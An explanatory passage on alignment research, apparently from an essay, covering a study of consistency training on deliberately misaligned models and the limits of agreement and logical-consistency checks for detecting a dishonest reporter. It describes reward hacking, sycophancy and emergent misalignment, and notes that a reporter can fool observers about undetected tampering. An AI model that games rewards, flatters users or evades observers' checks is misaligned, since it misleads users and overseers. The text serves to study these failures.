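In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models that already misbehaved. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 versions with known faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. This generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave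 much more widely. However, it made sycophancy more common.

Consistency training could increase some faults and reduce others, depending on how often they already occur. Suppose a method samples five answers to each question and trains the model on the majority view. If the model flatters the user in 70% of its answers, the majority view will be flattering about 84% of the time, and training will increase flattery. At 30%, the majority view will be flattering only 16% of the time, and training will reduce it.

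But that is probably not the main explanation here. Africa and Mani found evidence that the rule for selecting answers mattered less than how the labelling process itself shifted the model's behaviour. For example, if the prompts used to create labels draw out more flattery than ordinary prompts, training will make the extra flattery permanent.

This may also be why the two studies disagree about sycophancy. The DeepMind researchers took their labels from prompts that left out the user's opinion, so the model had no opinion to agree with. A model that Africa and Mani had fine-tuned to flatter people might not have had a source of answers so free of sycophancy. When training makes two answers agree, which answer it changes seems to matter more than the agreement itself.

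### What agreement shows about truth

If two heads give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement reveals errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Two heads that disagree on 10% of such questions have an average error rate of at least 5%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two heads that never disagree could both be wrong every time.

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, and about 99% of their shared answers are right. If they make all the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are still right only 90% of the time. f+ and f− share a world model, and a language model that answers twice uses the same parameters both times, so in both cases the errors are unlikely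 to be independent.

Logical consistency checks have a similar limit. A model that reverses every yes-or-no answer still gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, just as a network that swaps 0 and 1 still satisfies XOR. One trusted label is enough to reveal the reversal, but not f−, which is right on every question that people can label correctly.

To tell f+ from f−, engineers need questions that an observer would get wrong but someone else can answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person secretly tamper with the vault and then label what happened. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses and the person exploits one that observers overlook, a reporter that imitates those observers gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, passes the test. It would still miss tampering that relies on physics no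 person understands, and nobody can label those cases.
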